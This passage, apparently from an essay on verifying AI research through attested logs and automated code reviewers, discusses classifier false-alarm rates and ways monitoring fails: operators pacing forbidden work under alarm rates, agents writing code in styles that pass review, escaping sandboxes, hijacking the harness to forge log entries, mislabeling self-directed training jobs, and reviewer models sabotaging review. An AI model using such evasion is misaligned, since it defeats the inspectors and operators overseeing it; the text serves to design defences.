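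Attestation does not show whether the reviewer did its job well. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a widely used safety classifier called Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe messages and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. It screens conversations, so these rates are only a rough guide to how well a reviewer of research code would do. A code reviewer that wrongly flagged 11% of the 720,000 programs that 30,000 agents might write in a day would raise about 79,000 false alarms. Even one that wrongly flagged one program in a thousand would raise 720 a day, and checking those at ten minutes each would take 15 people working full time.

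The links between declarations could let an inspector ignore single alarms and investigate families of jobs that have many. With Llama Guard's error rates, a reviewer would flag about four programs in a harmless project of 40 and about 22 in a project where all 40 were forbidden. This works only if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to one another, and an agent that learns which style of code passes could write all 40 programs in that style. A project might also need only two or three forbidden steps among dozens of ordinary ones, which would add few alarms.

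Setting the threshold is also hard. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* points out that calibrating a program that scores unusual behavior requires known examples of attacks and defenses. For concealed AI research, the inspectors would probably have to stage the examples. An operator that knew the usual rate of false alarms could also limit its forbidden work so that the alarms it triggered stayed within that rate, and each false alarm would make the next excuse easier to believe. The two sides would need to agree in advance on what follows an alarm, such as replaying the session or interviewing the person who requested it.

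The log does let an inspector review old work again, provided the operator has to keep the full text and the inspector holds the hashes. The inspector can then check this year's log next year with better software, so an operator planning to hide something would have to fool future review software too.

### When the agent does not cooperate

All these limits depend on the harness staying in control of the agent. Jin and colleagues warn that if their measured wrapper has a flaw, the agent inside might run commands that bypass the guardrail while the chip continues to report the approved measurement. To prevent this, they accept only agents that consist of text instructions and contain no code of their own. A research agent can't meet that condition because it has to write and run code.

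A safer design would run the agent's programs in a different confidential virtual machine from the harness, so that a program that takes over its own machine doesn't also get the key that signs the log. The two machines would still share hardware and have to exchange files and results. OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment in 2026, so an inspector can't assume that a sandbox will contain a capable agent. If an agent took over the harness, the log entries whose hashes the inspector already held would remain reliable, but the agent could invent every later entry. Restarting the harness every day from its measured image, with a new key, would limit the damage unless the agent had left something in the files that the next session reads.

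An honest operator might also make false declarations. Suppose a company asks an agent to test a data loader, but the agent starts a job that trains a model for its own purposes and describes it as "data loader test". The company signs the declaration, and interviews with its staff would not reveal the problem because they believe the description. The harness should therefore fill in the number of GPUs, the hashes and the parent itself, and mark any description the agent wrote as the agent's claim.

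The threat of sanctions may deter a company or a government, but a model may not care what happens to either. An uncooperative model could also undermine the review, because the company's reviewing model may well be a copy of it. Scher lists sabotage by reviewers among the things an inspector must rule out. Using a reviewer from another developer would reduce that risk, but that reviewer would need to see the company's code inside a sealed environment.

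A harness that still works blocks the nineteenth job whether a dishonest researcher or a dishonest model requested it. Scher thinks people would raise fewer legal and moral objections to close monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers. An honest company also has reasons to want an accurate log of what its agents do, so it might accept this monitoring more readily than other kinds of inspection.
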